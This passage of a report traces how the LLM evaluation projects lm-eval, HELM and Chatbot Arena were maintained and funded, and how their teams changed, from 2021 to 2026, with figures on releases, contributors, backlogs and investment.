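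The leaderboard also gave Hugging Face, a company with paid engineers, an interest in maintaining lm-eval. Its staff did much of the work to add chat templates, which users had long requested, in version 0.4.3 in mid-2024. In the next version, four people from the company contributed the official tests for the leaderboard's second edition, so that anyone could reproduce its rankings with one short command. They also made it possible to run multiple copies of a large model, each split across several processors.

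Hugging Face was therefore a donor, a heavy user and a source of labour, which would have been a risk if lm-eval had depended on the company. Releases of the harness continued after Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in 2025.

EleutherAI says hundreds of papers have used lm-eval and dozens of organisations use it internally, including Nvidia and the AI company Cohere. These organisations pay nothing, because the licence lets anyone use the code for free, but some contribute fixes.

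### The version 0.4.0 rewrite

Before December 2023, adding a test to lm-eval meant writing a Python class that loaded the data, built each prompt, requested the right kind of answer from the model and calculated the score. Contributors first had to understand much of the harness, and reviewers had to read the code closely enough to trust it.

Version 0.4.0 moved most of this into configuration files. A simple multiple-choice test might now need only this (the test is invented):

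```yaml
task: school_science
dataset_path: example-lab/school-science
test_split: test
output_type: multiple_choice
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_choice: "{{choices}}"
doc_to_target: "{{answer}}"
metric_list:
  - metric: acc
```

The second and third lines specify where the questions are stored. The line beginning `output_type` selects the shared code that compares the probabilities of the permitted answers. The next three lines name the dataset columns that hold the question, the choices and the correct answer, and set the wording of the prompt. The last two set accuracy as the score.

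A contributor can write such a file without knowing how the scoring works, and a reviewer can check it in a few minutes. One file can reuse another's settings and change only a line or two, which suits translations and prompt variants. Users can keep private tests in their own folder and still run them with the standard harness. In December 2025 the maintainers added a `validate` command, which lets contributors check a file for mistakes before anyone else reviews it. More complicated tests still need some Python, but the file can call a short function for the unusual part and leave the rest to the shared code.

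Contributions rose sharply. The release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms list four first-time contributors in version 0.3.0 and 34 in version 0.4.0, which took about a year. The next release, less than two months later, had another 28. Many of the new tests were in languages that the core team could hardly have covered alone, including Basque, Korean, Norwegian and Moroccan Arabic. The configuration files helped, but the leaderboard was drawing attention to lm-eval at the same time, and the two effects are impossible to separate.

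The rewrite, version 0.4.0, contained roughly 280 changes, more than half of them by Hailey Schoelkopf and Lintang Sutawika. Volunteers and staff moved the old tests to the new format one by one. Version 0.4.0 sometimes cut off a model's answer too early, which the team corrected in the next release. It also overstated the margin of error for groups of tests such as MMLU, a bug that remained until version 0.4.2.

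The New York University lab had faced a similar choice and gave up jiant instead of rebuilding it for prompted models. EleutherAI rebuilt lm-eval and had people available to spend the next few months repairing it. This is the clearest point in lm-eval's history where having an organisation behind it probably mattered.

Making tests easier to contribute also means that more of them can break, and their authors may never return to fix them. The maintainers sometimes drop tests. In version 0.4.3, they removed an Arabic version of MMLU because they doubted the quality of its automatic translation, and added one built from Arabic material.

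### Four changes of maintainer

The record of who published each release shows how often the work changed hands.

| Versions | Dates | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| First release to 0.2.0 | 2021 to 2022 | Leo Gao |
| 0.3.0 | Late 2022 | Jonathan Tow |
| 0.4.0 | December 2023 | Stella Biderman |
| 0.4.1 to 0.4.4 | 2024 | Hailey Schoelkopf |
| 0.4.5 to 0.4.9.1 | Late 2024 to August 2025 | Baber Abbasi |

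Schoelkopf and Sutawika did most of the work on version 0.4.0 of lm-eval, and Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, published it. The harness continued after Gao went to work at OpenAI, a kind of transition that most student-built code never faces.

The handovers worked because each successor was already involved. Abbasi made about 20 of the changes in version 0.4.0, signed the notes for version 0.4.4 with Schoelkopf and Sutawika, and took over publishing with the next release. Schoelkopf signed the notes for that release but not for any later one. Schoelkopf's last listed change, in version 0.4.6, updated the file that names the people responsible for reviewing code.

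The team has shrunk. Three people signed the release notes for version 0.4.5, and two signed those for the next three versions. Sutawika was listed at EleutherAI in the 2024 paper but now gives Carnegie Mellon University as an affiliation, and made none of the changes in versions 0.4.9.1 or 0.4.12. Abbasi appears to be the only person who still does the core work regularly.

Releases slowed too. In September 2024 the team hoped to publish about one a month, and it roughly managed this for the rest of the year. In 2025, about four months passed between versions 0.4.8 and 0.4.9. During that gap somebody published an unofficial package called `lmeval-trunk`, which, judging by its name, was probably built from the unreleased code.

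None of this shows up in the usual measure of dependence on one person. Ecosyste.ms gives lm-eval a development distribution score of 0.717, which means the most active committer made 247 of 872 commits. The score covers only 59 people, but versions 0.4.0 and 0.4.1 together brought in 62 newcomers, so the score is probably several years old.

Version 0.4.12 allows a newer estimate, based on changes instead of commits. Sutawika and colleagues list 59 changes, 13 by a newcomer with the username Chessing234 and 10 by Abbasi. The score gives every change equal weight and leaves out the work of reviewing other people's changes, so 1 − 13/59, or about 0.78, looks very healthy. Most of Chessing234's changes were small corrections, while Abbasi's included a redesign of the code that finds and loads tests, several repairs to model connections, and the release itself.

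An automatic check in August 2025 found that a second person had approved 22 of the latest 30 changes merged into the harness. The other eight had no recorded approval, which is hard to avoid on a small team, where a maintainer has few colleagues to ask for a review.

### Who pays for the work

No public document found for lm-eval gives a budget for its upkeep, and its release records list no salary, grant or contract. The 2024 paper lists EleutherAI as the affiliation of its lead authors, Biderman, Schoelkopf and Sutawika, and of Abbasi. The nonprofit probably paid some of them for at least part of this work, but affiliation alone does not prove it, because EleutherAI's volunteers also use its name.

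The repository has no funding file, the standard place on GitHub to ask users for donations. Upkeep therefore seems to depend on EleutherAI's general income and on other employers letting their staff contribute.

Zenodo, an archive for research software, stores each release with a list of its authors. The record for version 0.4.12 lists 30 people, 11 of them with a place of work. Five list universities or public research institutes, including MIT, Charles University in Prague and a language technology centre in the Basque Country. The other six list companies, including IBM, the AI company Mistral and the South Korean brokerage Shinhan Securities. Only Biderman lists EleutherAI, along with the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. Abbasi lists no place of work. These entries show where people worked when the record was made, which may not be where they worked when they contributed.

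Many of these contributors look after the parts they use. Hanwool Albert Lee, of the Korean brokerage, added several Korean tests. James Michaelov, at MIT, added a multilingual grammar test in 2025 and corrected the address of a related dataset the following year. These tests, at least, have informal maintainers whom EleutherAI doesn't pay.

Companies mostly want lm-eval to work with their own products. IBM developers have added and fixed a connection to IBM's model service. One of them, Kiersten Stokes, has also tidied the documentation and fixed bugs that had little to do with IBM. Version 0.4.12 added connections for Nvidia's software and Intel's chips.

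This help is real, but companies contribute what serves their own interests, and the maintainers inherit the code if the company loses interest. Version 0.4.3 added integrations with two products from Neural Magic, which made software for running models efficiently. Abbasi deleted them about a year later. Deleting code is easy, but the core team has to decide that nobody needs it any more and deal with anyone who does.

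General maintenance attracts fewer sponsors. In early 2025 attackers compromised `tj-actions/changed-files`, an outside tool that many projects, including lm-eval, ran automatically on proposed changes. A first-time contributor reported the problem and supplied a fix. A common defence against such attacks is to pin each outside tool to an exact, known version. The automatic check that August found that lm-eval had pinned none of its four outside tools and had no published policy for reporting security problems.

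### The harness in 2026

lm-eval was still active in 2026, with releases in February and May. The package's official classification is still "alpha", the label for early, unstable software, more than five years after the project began.

The main structural change came in December 2025, when Sutawika and colleagues made the basic installation lighter for version 0.4.10. It no longer includes PyTorch and `transformers`, two large packages that people don't need if they test models through a company's API. A fault in one model connection is also less likely to stop people who use a different one.

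Version 0.4.12, released on 11 May 2026, had 26 first-time contributors. It added four model connections and included many corrections. One correction fixed the harness's median calculation, which had been returning an arbitrary value.

The least reassuring figure is the backlog. At the start of September 2025, 628 issues and proposed changes were open, compared with 7 open issues for AlpacaEval in December 2024, just before its releases stopped. (GitHub's total combines the two kinds, so it is easy to mistake for a count of bugs.)

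Whether this shows neglect or heavy use depends on how quickly new items arrive. GitHub numbers issues and proposed changes in a single sequence, so the numbers in the release notes give a rough estimate of that rate.

| Period | New issues and proposed changes | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 to December 2022 | about 360 | 13 |
| December 2022 to December 2023 | about 700 | 58 |
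| December 2023 to August 2025 | about 2,150 | 107 |
| August 2025 to May 2026 | about 550 | 60 |

By September 2025 people had opened more than 3,200 items and closed about four in five of them. The 628 still open equalled six months of new items at the rate of the preceding period. SourcePulse's *lm-evaluation-harness*, an automatic summary that seems to date from around August 2025, counts 66 proposed changes and 48 issues in 30 days and gives a typical response time of one day. The project doesn't look abandoned, unlike jiant, whose 77 open items built up because nobody was closing any.

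Some contributions have nevertheless waited a long time. A volunteer proposed adding HumanEval, one of the best-known tests of programming ability, in about June 2024, and it first appeared about eight months later, in version 0.4.8. A set of social bias tests, proposed in December 2023, took about a year and a half. The contributors may have caused part of the delay by being slow to answer a reviewer's questions.

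All 59 changes in version 0.4.12 were proposed around or after the time of version 0.4.10, a few months earlier, and none came from the hundreds of older items in the backlog. The backlog seems to form because the maintainers deal with recent proposals while their authors are still around to answer questions, and proposals that miss this period tend to stay open indefinitely. This is a sensible way for a small team to work, though it is discouraging for anyone whose contribution arrived in a busy month.

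Bug reports may get less attention from the maintainers than proposed changes. The automatic check in August 2025, which counts only activity by people with a formal role in the project, found just two instances of issue activity in 90 days. A report that includes a fix leaves the maintainers much less to do than one that only describes the problem.

So the backlog mostly reflects heavy use and too few people to review what users send. It is weak evidence of whether the harness works, since the same team kept repairing model connections and faulty tests throughout. The small number of people who can approve a repair is a more worrying sign for lm-eval's future.

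The fall in new items since August 2025 is harder to interpret. The closure of the leaderboard may have reduced interest, and some researchers have moved to frameworks designed for agents. Better code may also produce fewer complaints. If the decline continues, Abbasi will have less to review, but there will also be fewer people who could become the next maintainer.

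## 2021 to 2026: HELM at Stanford, from a fifty-author study to maintenance mode

Researchers at Stanford created HELM's repository on 29 November 2021, fifteen months after EleutherAI's volunteers created theirs. They started with advantages the volunteers lacked, including research grants, a famous university's name and access to models that companies kept private. HELM nevertheless had the shorter active life, not much longer than jiant's. Its first public version came out on 17 November 2022, and development ended about three and a half years later, on 1 June 2026.

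### The plan for a living benchmark

In 2022 it was hard to compare language models because developers each picked their own tests. For *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) looked up which datasets researchers had used to test more than 40 models. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic had no test datasets in common. On average, models had results on only 17.9% of the tests the Stanford team considered central.

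The team therefore set out to test every model on the same tasks in the same way. They first listed the possible uses of a language model and the qualities people might want in one, then chose the parts they could feasibly cover. They called each use a scenario; one example is answering questions about a story. Of the study's 42 scenarios, 16 formed the core and the other 26 tested particular skills and risks, such as reasoning or reciting copyrighted books.

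The team measured up to seven qualities for each of the 16 core scenarios: accuracy, efficiency, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias and toxicity. Calibration is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Robustness is whether its answers stay correct after small changes to the question, such as typing errors, and fairness is whether they stay correct after changes such as a switch of dialect. Bias and toxicity concern stereotypes and offensive language in what the model writes. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and quality.

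The extra measurements could reveal weaknesses that accuracy alone would not. On NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, Microsoft and Nvidia's TNLG v2 model scored 72.6%, the third-best result. Its score fell to 38.9% when the team altered the text slightly and counted the worst case.

The team ran 30 models from 12 organisations, which raised the average coverage of the core scenarios from 17.9% to 96%. They published every prompt and every response, along with the code. They promised that HELM would be "a living benchmark for the community" and that they would keep adding tests, measurements and models to it.

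Fifty people wrote the HELM paper, and the host institution made a real difference at this stage. HELM belongs to the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which grew out of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to Liang and colleagues, the centre brought the authors together and used its relationships with AI companies to gain access to their models. Of the 30 models evaluated, 10 were open for anyone to download, 17 had limited access and 3 were closed. A doctoral student writing to these companies alone would probably have got much less access.

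### What the promise cost

HELM's results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each scenario. Keeping the table full requires running each new model on every scenario and each new scenario on every model.

The 2022 study took 4,939 runs, or about 165 for each model. That is more than the number of scenarios, 42, because the team split some scenarios into parts, such as one for each subject in MMLU. Altogether the models received 17.4 million requests, an average of about 580,000 each, and processed 12.2 billion tokens.

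The team spent $38,001 on commercial APIs and used about 19,500 GPU hours to run the open models. At an assumed $2 an hour, the GPU time would have cost $39,000, for a total of about $77,000. A research engineer probably costs Stanford more than that each year. So although HELM used a lot of computing for an academic project, the computing was likely cheaper in the long run than the staff it needed.

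The team still had to save resources, so they tested each model on at most 1,000 questions from a dataset and repeated each test with only three random selections of solved examples. Liang and colleagues warned that, as a result, some differences between models might not be statistically significant. They also gave "limited engineering resources" as one reason for leaving scenarios out.

The table grew quickly at first. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) used scores for 37 models from HELM version 0.2.2, released in March 2023, and for seven more from version 0.2.3, released that July. Anyone who then added a scenario had to run it on all 44 models or leave gaps. Some gaps were unavoidable, because a model can't be run on a new scenario after its provider has withdrawn it.

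The tests also become less reliable over time, because HELM's questions are public and a developer can train a model on them, by accident or on purpose. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes how researchers deliberately trained "cheating" models on the test questions from ten HELM scenarios. To keep the rankings meaningful, a maintainer has to replace such tests from time to time, and each replacement starts a new column of results.

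A living benchmark is a heavier commitment than most evaluation code, because it goes out of date within months if nobody works on it. The MMLU paper made no promise to keep testing new models, so Hendrycks could leave its code alone after publication.

### Fewer general tests, more leaderboards

Stanford soon stopped trying to run everything on every model. Its HELM Lite ranking used ten scenarios, covering general knowledge, science, medicine, law, stories, translation and mathematics. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* used HELM Lite for its experiment because it took much less computing than the full set of 42 scenarios.

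A later ranking, HELM Capabilities, was smaller still, with five tests: GPQA, a harder version of MMLU, a test of following instructions, a set of realistic user requests and a set of competition mathematics problems. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm* lists all five among the additions in version 0.5.5, from April 2025. That version also added adaptive sampling, which chooses questions during the test so that a model needs to answer fewer of them.

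While the general ranking shrank, the number of specialised rankings grew. The front page of HELM's documentation lists ten papers that used the framework, including studies of models for image generation, image understanding, audio and medicine. Version 0.5.5 alone added or updated 31 medical tests and about 20 audio tests. It also added nine business tests for IBM and human translations of two older tests into 11 African languages.

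This was a sensible way to use the framework, because a medical researcher could write the tests and use HELM for the model connections, logs and website. But each test added its own data source and its own ways of failing, and it stayed in the collection after the paper about it was finished.

The release notes list many of the resulting repairs. In version 0.5.2 the maintainers fixed a broken test by making their own copy of its source files, and in 0.5.3 they deleted many models that were no longer supported. In version 0.5.5 they switched off an automatic check of a mathematics test because of a copyright takedown. In version 0.5.6 they corrected the download address for TruthfulQA, whose repository was inactive by then.

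Some repairs affected scores directly, and the same chat model could have got a different score on each of three successive versions of HELM. Until June 2025, HELM did not apply chat templates to models run through Hugging Face's software, though lm-eval had supported them for about a year by then. HELM's maintainers added the templates in version 0.5.6 but left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, which they added six weeks later in version 0.5.7.

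### From fifty authors to one engineer

By the middle of May 2025, about a year before development ended, 128 accounts had made 4,497 commits to HELM, according to Ecosyste.ms' *helm*.

| Committer | All commits | Commits in the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Lee | 1,097 | 35 |
| Yifan Mai | 1,052 | 514 |
| Percy Liang | 313 | 0 |
| Dilara Soylu | 265 | 0 |
| Yian Zhang | 165 | 0 |
| Dimitris Tsipras | 149 | 0 |
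| All others | 1,456 | 236 |
| Total | 4,497 | 785 |

The development distribution score, which is one minus the busiest committer's share, looks healthy over the whole period:

1 − 1,097/4,497 = 0.756

That is slightly better than lm-eval's 0.717. For the latest year alone it is much worse:

1 − 514/785 = 0.345

Mai made 65% of the commits that year. That figure understates how much the project depended on one person, because two automated accounts that update files and version numbers made 71 of the 785 commits. Excluding those, Mai made 514 of 714 commits, or 72%, and the score falls to 0.28. The other 43 people made 200 commits, and 23 of them made only one each.

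HELM had already changed leading developers once, from Lee to Mai. Before the latest year, Lee had made 1,062 commits and Mai 538. Lee was one of the study's three lead authors, while Mai was among the 41 whom the paper lists as neither lead authors nor major contributors. The handover seems to have gone well, since Mai published release after release. But afterward nobody else was doing comparable work, so in 2025 HELM had no obvious successor to Mai, whereas EleutherAI had had one in Abbasi.

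The balance did not change over the following summer. According to Ecosyste.ms, Mai submitted about 71% of the changes proposed in the year to August 2025. Only Mai and Percy Liang, the professor who led the original study, had accounts with permission to publish new versions of the package.

SCAI's *Yifan MAI* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, describes Mai as a research engineer at Stanford CRFM and the lead maintainer of HELM. Mai had previously worked at Google, on the machine learning library TensorFlow and large-scale data processing software, and at the online course company Coursera. Having a professional engineer in a paid post was a stronger arrangement than any of the student projects had, but it also meant that a large part of HELM's upkeep depended on one job.

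The job involved handling users' questions as well as writing code. Of the 428 issues recorded by the end of August 2025, 139 had the label "user question". Mai had opened 174 of the 428, apparently in part to keep track of work to be done.

The students among the original authors had moved on from the code. Of the 50 authors, only Mai and Lee made any commits in the year to May 2025. The other 48 may have graduated, changed jobs or turned to other research, but the commit history does not show which. The paper does not identify which authors were students, although according to its acknowledgements, Rishi Bommasani, who made 132 commits, held a federal fellowship for graduate students.

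HELM's researchers left its code much as researchers on smaller papers do, but the Stanford centre employed an engineer who stayed. Other people still joined the project, and Ecosyste.ms lists 37 contributors to version 0.5.5. The newcomers added many tests, but few of them helped with general upkeep.

### Who paid, and for what

HELM's named backers and partners all supported something new.

| Year | Backer or partner | What the support was for |
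|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Google, through a joint programme with Stanford HAI | The original study |
| 2022 | Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation | The original study |
| 2022 | Together Computer, a cloud company | Computing for the open models |
| 2022 | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI | Access, help or credits for testing their own models |
| 2025 | Stanford HAI's industrial affiliates programme, with LVMH as research partner | A leaderboard for long documents |
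| 2025 | Arabic.AI, as a partner | A leaderboard for Arabic |

The entries for 2022 come from the acknowledgements in the paper by Liang and colleagues. Together Computer's contribution used machines at Stanford, ETH Zurich, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and elsewhere. The acknowledgements list no money for running the benchmark after publication, although Liang and colleagues promise continuous updates in the paper.

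Stanford CRFM (2025) announced the later leaderboards on its blog, HELM Long Context in September and HELM Arabic in December. The news site 4o4-ai reports that CRFM produced HELM Long Context in a research collaboration with the luxury goods group LVMH, with funding from the industrial affiliates programme. Companies pay to join such programmes at Stanford in return for closer contact with its researchers.

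HELM Long Context tests whether models can use very long inputs. The team ran ten models on five tasks with 100 questions each, for a total of 5,000 requests. The 2022 study had used thousands of times as many, but its requests averaged about 700 tokens, while those in the new tests could contain up to 128,000 words. GPT-4.1 had the highest average score, 0.588. It also led the general Capabilities ranking, which had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the long-context ranking.

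HELM added these long-document tests over versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.7, changing their names and metrics along the way. The grant paid for the leaderboard, but someone still had to keep the tests running after it was published.

HELM Arabic followed a similar pattern. *HELM Arabic*, by Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, describes seven existing tests of Arabic, including school exam questions and a translation of MMLU. A model from Arabic.AI, which collaborated on the leaderboard, had the highest average score and came first on six of the seven tests. Readers may reasonably question a partner's win, but they can at least check it, because HELM publishes every request and response. The announcement does not disclose whether Arabic.AI paid anything.

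The choice of models also shows a limit of this kind of ranking. The team switched off reasoning mode where they could and left out any model that always reasons before it answers. This made the comparison more even but excluded some of the models that users might most want to know about.

Other money must have paid for upkeep, most likely the money that paid Mai's salary. Stanford has not published where that money came from or how Mai divided time between old tests and new ones. Some of the money may have come from the affiliates. The repository has no funding file for soliciting donations, so HELM's users had no easy way to contribute anything except code.

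Stanford did pay for maintenance, by employing an engineer who did a great deal of it for several years. But there is no record of money set aside specifically for maintenance, with a fixed term and a plan for renewal. Partners paid for leaderboards that reflected their own interests, and general repairs had to fit around those projects.

### The policy of 1 June 2026

HELM's development ended with a written policy, which many projects never produce. Volunteers now maintain HELM as well as their time allows. They will not develop new features or add results to the leaderboards, and releases no longer follow a schedule.

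Under the policy, outsiders can still contribute code that connects HELM to a notable new model or adds a notable new test. A model or test is notable if many people use it, a peer-reviewed publication describes it, or it matters a lot to a particular community. But the maintainers will not run the new model for the official leaderboards. A user may therefore be able to test a 2027 model with HELM and compare the result with an official table that stops in 2026.

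The living benchmark has therefore ended, though the harness survives for now. Running new models for the rankings was the open-ended part of the 2022 promise, and volunteers would find it the hardest part to continue because it requires money for computing as well as time.

HELM's rules for contributors protect the maintainers' time. Anyone with a proposal must first open an issue and wait for a maintainer to reply. If they send code without an issue attached, the maintainers will close it unmerged. The maintainers also ask people not to send tests they made up themselves or "low-effort" variants of existing models. The wording suggests they had received a fair number of both.

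The maintainers have also ended research collaborations, writing that they can no longer support them "due to the lack of bandwidth". These collaborations had produced the specialised leaderboards, and at least one had brought in outside money, so HELM also loses its only visible source of new funding.

People may still copy the code and develop it separately. The maintainers ask anyone who plans a public fork to discuss it with them first, to credit HELM and not to claim Stanford's endorsement. The policy recommends that users who need active support consider other open-source frameworks, and it lists some. jiant's closing notice had not suggested any alternatives. For HELM users, lm-eval is an obvious candidate for standard tests, and Inspect for tests of agents.

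The stated reason for ending the collaborations is lack of time. Neither the policy nor the notice on the front page of the documentation gives a reason for ending development as a whole. A few lines below the notice, the front page still describes the official leaderboards as containing results for "recent models".

HELM entered maintenance mode four weeks after Stanford announced a reorganisation of its AI research. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026), published on 4 May, announced that HAI would combine with the university's data science initiative and keep the HAI name. The new institute has more than 400 scholars, and its director, James Landay, intends open science and open-source code to be its defining commitment. The announcement mentions HAI's centre for studying foundation models but not HELM, and no public statement connects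 the merger to HELM's change of status. The timing alone is poor evidence of a connection, since a merger this large would have overlapped with many other decisions at the university.

### Before and after the end

HELM's releases gave little warning of the policy. Mai published three versions in the ten months up to the start of August 2025, and nine more, from 0.5.8 to 0.5.16, followed over the next nine months. Stanford CRFM's *crfm-helm 0.5.16* (2026) came out on 30 April, a month before the policy took effect.

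Less work seems to have been going into HELM even as its releases became more frequent, judging by the numbers GitHub assigns to issues and proposed changes. These numbers rose by about 75 a month between October 2024 and August 2025, and then by about 45 a month up to the beginning of June 2026. Both rates are rough estimates from the highest numbers in the release notes and in a later correction.

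Version 0.5.16 also requires Hugging Face's `datasets` library at version 3.1 or later, but below 4.0. This restriction protects HELM from the change that stopped many tests from working in July 2025. But nine months after that change, HELM's maintainers had not moved to 4.0, so a volunteer may eventually have to find and convert any tests that still need the older version.

The GitHub figures for August 2025 come from Ecosyste.ms, and those for November 2026 come from Enterprise DNA's *HELM*, an entry in a software directory.

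| | Late August 2025 | Mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 0.5.7 | 0.5.16 |
| Releases in the previous 90 days | 2 | 0 |
| Time since the last change to the code | Less than a day | 74 days |
| Open issues | 153 | 75 |
| Stars | 2,433 | 2,970 |
| Forks | 327 | 436 |

HELM is in maintenance mode but not dormant. The April version was still the latest in November, but the last change to the code was made around the beginning of September, so volunteers did some work over the summer. The median wait for a first reply to an issue was 52 days.

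On 3 June 2026, two days after the policy took effect, Mai and colleagues added a correction to their post on HELM Arabic. Two of the seven tests include questions about a passage of text, and a bug had left the passages out since the leaderboard appeared in December. Fixing it changed some of the scores slightly. Maintenance mode still allows repairs to serious faults like this one, but the correction took nearly six months even though HELM had a paid engineer for most of that time.

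Two of the figures in the table are misleading. The number of open issues fell by half, after already falling from 296 in December 2023, so HELM's backlog kept shrinking as its development came to an end. lm-eval has a much larger backlog and is still active.

GitHub stars are also a poor guide to whether a project is still being developed. HELM gained about 1.2 stars a day between August 2025 and July 2026, and about 1.3 a day from July to November. The announcement that development had ended made no visible difference to the rate.

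Enterprise DNA also gives HELM a health score of 51 out of 100, based on 41.1 of a possible 80 points. HELM gets no points for releases or replies to issues. It gets 26.1 out of 30 for recent activity, and it gets all 15 points for having a maintainer because an organisation owns the repository. Stanford's ownership therefore accounts for more than a third of HELM's points, although Stanford no longer promises active development.

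Some of HELM's code may continue to be maintained elsewhere. PyPI (2025), the public index of Python packages, lists a version that Nvidia maintains for itself and released on 31 October 2025. Another package, `medhelm`, contains the medical tests, and someone at Pacific AI published version 0.5.15 on 18 March (PyPI, 2026). Both packages existed before HELM entered maintenance mode, so they are evidence that companies wanted their own copies, but they don't show that either company has agreed to take over the original.

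## 2023 to 2026: student-built evaluations that found a lasting home

HELM's development ended despite its paid staff and the backing of a famous university, while some evaluations started by a few students, or by volunteers in several countries, kept going. Chatbot Arena's founders turned it into a company, SWE-bench's research group kept building on it, and MTEB's users took over much of its maintenance.

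A project with many users attracts hosts and funders, so it is easy to give them too much credit for its success. Support that arrived after an evaluation became popular cannot have made it popular, though it may have prevented a later collapse.

### Chatbot Arena becomes a company

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced the site that May, a week after it opened. LMSYS is a research collective with members at UC Berkeley. The project later renamed itself LMArena and described the original team as "just a handful of PhD students and undergrads".

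The first rankings used Elo ratings, a system from chess. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

In the first week, Vicuna-13B was rated 1169 and Koala-13B was rated 1082. With that 87-point gap, Vicuna is expected to win about 62% of their contests. After each vote the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more when the result is a surprise. A new model can be rated this way without meeting every other model.

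LMSYS wanted a test for open-ended requests, which lm-eval and HELM handled poorly because they relied on academic datasets. HELM's team had to replace questions that developers might have trained on, whereas Arena's visitors keep supplying new ones and vote on the answers for free. But someone has to run the website, arrange access to dozens of models and attract voters. Arena would stop collecting votes without that work, while people can keep using a harness for a while after its maintainers leave.

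| Date | Use | Host and money |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,700 votes on nine models | LMSYS and Berkeley, with donated computing |
| Spring 2024 | Over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models | LMSYS and Berkeley, with gifts only |
| April to May 2025 | Over 3 million votes on more than 400 models | New company, which raises $100 million |
| January 2026 | Over 5 million users a month | Raises another $150 million |
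| June 2026 | Over 82 million votes, 10 million users a month | Revenue at a rate of $100 million a year |

The early support was modest. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, donated computing for the launch. LMSYS (2024) explained in a policy first published in March 2024 that the project ran entirely on gifts of money, cloud credits and API credits, with "no strings attached". By then Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, could call their own project one of the most referenced rankings of language models. AI companies' use of it supports that claim, since Arena had hosted more than 300 tests of unreleased models by April 2025.

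The project left LMSYS for its own website in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons. For some months afterwards, LMArena still relied on "a team of contributors and advisors". SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported that the founders announced a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., on 17 April 2025. They admitted they had not fully worked out how it would make money.

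Investors put in $100 million a month later without waiting for the answer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led this first round with UC Investments, which manages the University of California's investments. UC Investments also co-led the second round, which valued the company at $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) by Cooley, the company's law firm. A third round in October 2026 raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) explains that the revenue comes from a paid evaluation service, which the company introduced in September 2025.

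Arena was clearly in wide use before investors backed it. Students and their colleagues ran it on gifts for two years, and investors deserve no credit for that period. Berkeley deserves some credit, because the team worked in one of its labs and LMArena's old blog listed the Berkeley professors Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez among its advisers.

The company probably mattered more for what happened next. Some of the founders had just graduated and wanted to keep working on Arena. Students' code often loses its maintainers when they graduate. A company could pay the founders salaries, which cloud credits could not cover. Arena might have survived without the company, since a donor or another university might have hired the same people.

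### What happened to FastChat and to Arena's independence

FastChat, the software behind the original site, did less well. It connected the models, displayed their answers, collected the votes and calculated the ratings. All of it was open source in 2024, and LMSYS pointed out that anyone could use it to run another arena.

LMArena has acknowledged that nobody has maintained FastChat since the project became a company, but the decline began earlier. The page *fschat vulnerabilities*, from the software security company Snyk, dates the last of the package's 44 versions to 11 February 2024, fourteen months before the founders announced the company.

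The team stopped releasing FastChat while Arena was still an academic project with a fast-growing audience. The most likely reason is that the website took up their time. They needed only one working copy of the code to run the website, whereas a public release would also have had to work on other people's machines.

Old code that runs a public website is also a security risk. Snyk lists four high-severity flaws in FastChat's last version. NIST's *CVE-2026-6608 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes another, in the page where users compare two models side by side. Somebody had corrected the mistake in one file but missed it in three others. An active maintainer who knew the code would have been more likely to catch all four. DepScope's *fschat*, an automatic summary, still reports about 14,000 downloads a week. Automated systems may account for many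 of them, but some people are probably running FastChat without knowing that nobody maintains it.

The company rebuilt the website and wrote a new ranking package, Arena-Rank, which is open source and more than 30 times as fast as FastChat's version. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which fits the ratings to all the votes at once instead of adjusting them after each vote. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lists only this ranking code and a fraction of the data as open. An outsider can check how Arena turns votes into ratings but can apparently no longer set up a copy of the current site, though this matters less because a copy would have no voters.

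The change in Arena's independence matters more. It now sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. The founders promised in 2025 that the ranking would never favour any provider, and argued that the business depends on trust. That argument is sensible, since a ranking that appears to be for sale is of little use to anyone. But companies that pay for evaluations also want a high rank, and outsiders see only some of the votes. The gifts had created a weaker conflict of interest of the same kind, because API credits normally come from model providers.

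Private testing can make a ranking favour large companies without any dishonesty. Arena's current policy lets a developer test several unreleased variants of a model and see the results before deciding what to release. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and chance moves each rating up or down by a typical 10 points. The highest-rated one will look, on average, about 15 points better than it is. Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, which should remove most of the luck. The company can still choose the variant that voters liked best, an advantage that a developer with only one model doesn't have.

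### SWE-bench stays with its research group

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. Its 2,294 tasks are problems reported on GitHub in 12 Python projects, and the score is the percentage that the model resolves. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 850 tasks from Django alone, a framework for building websites.

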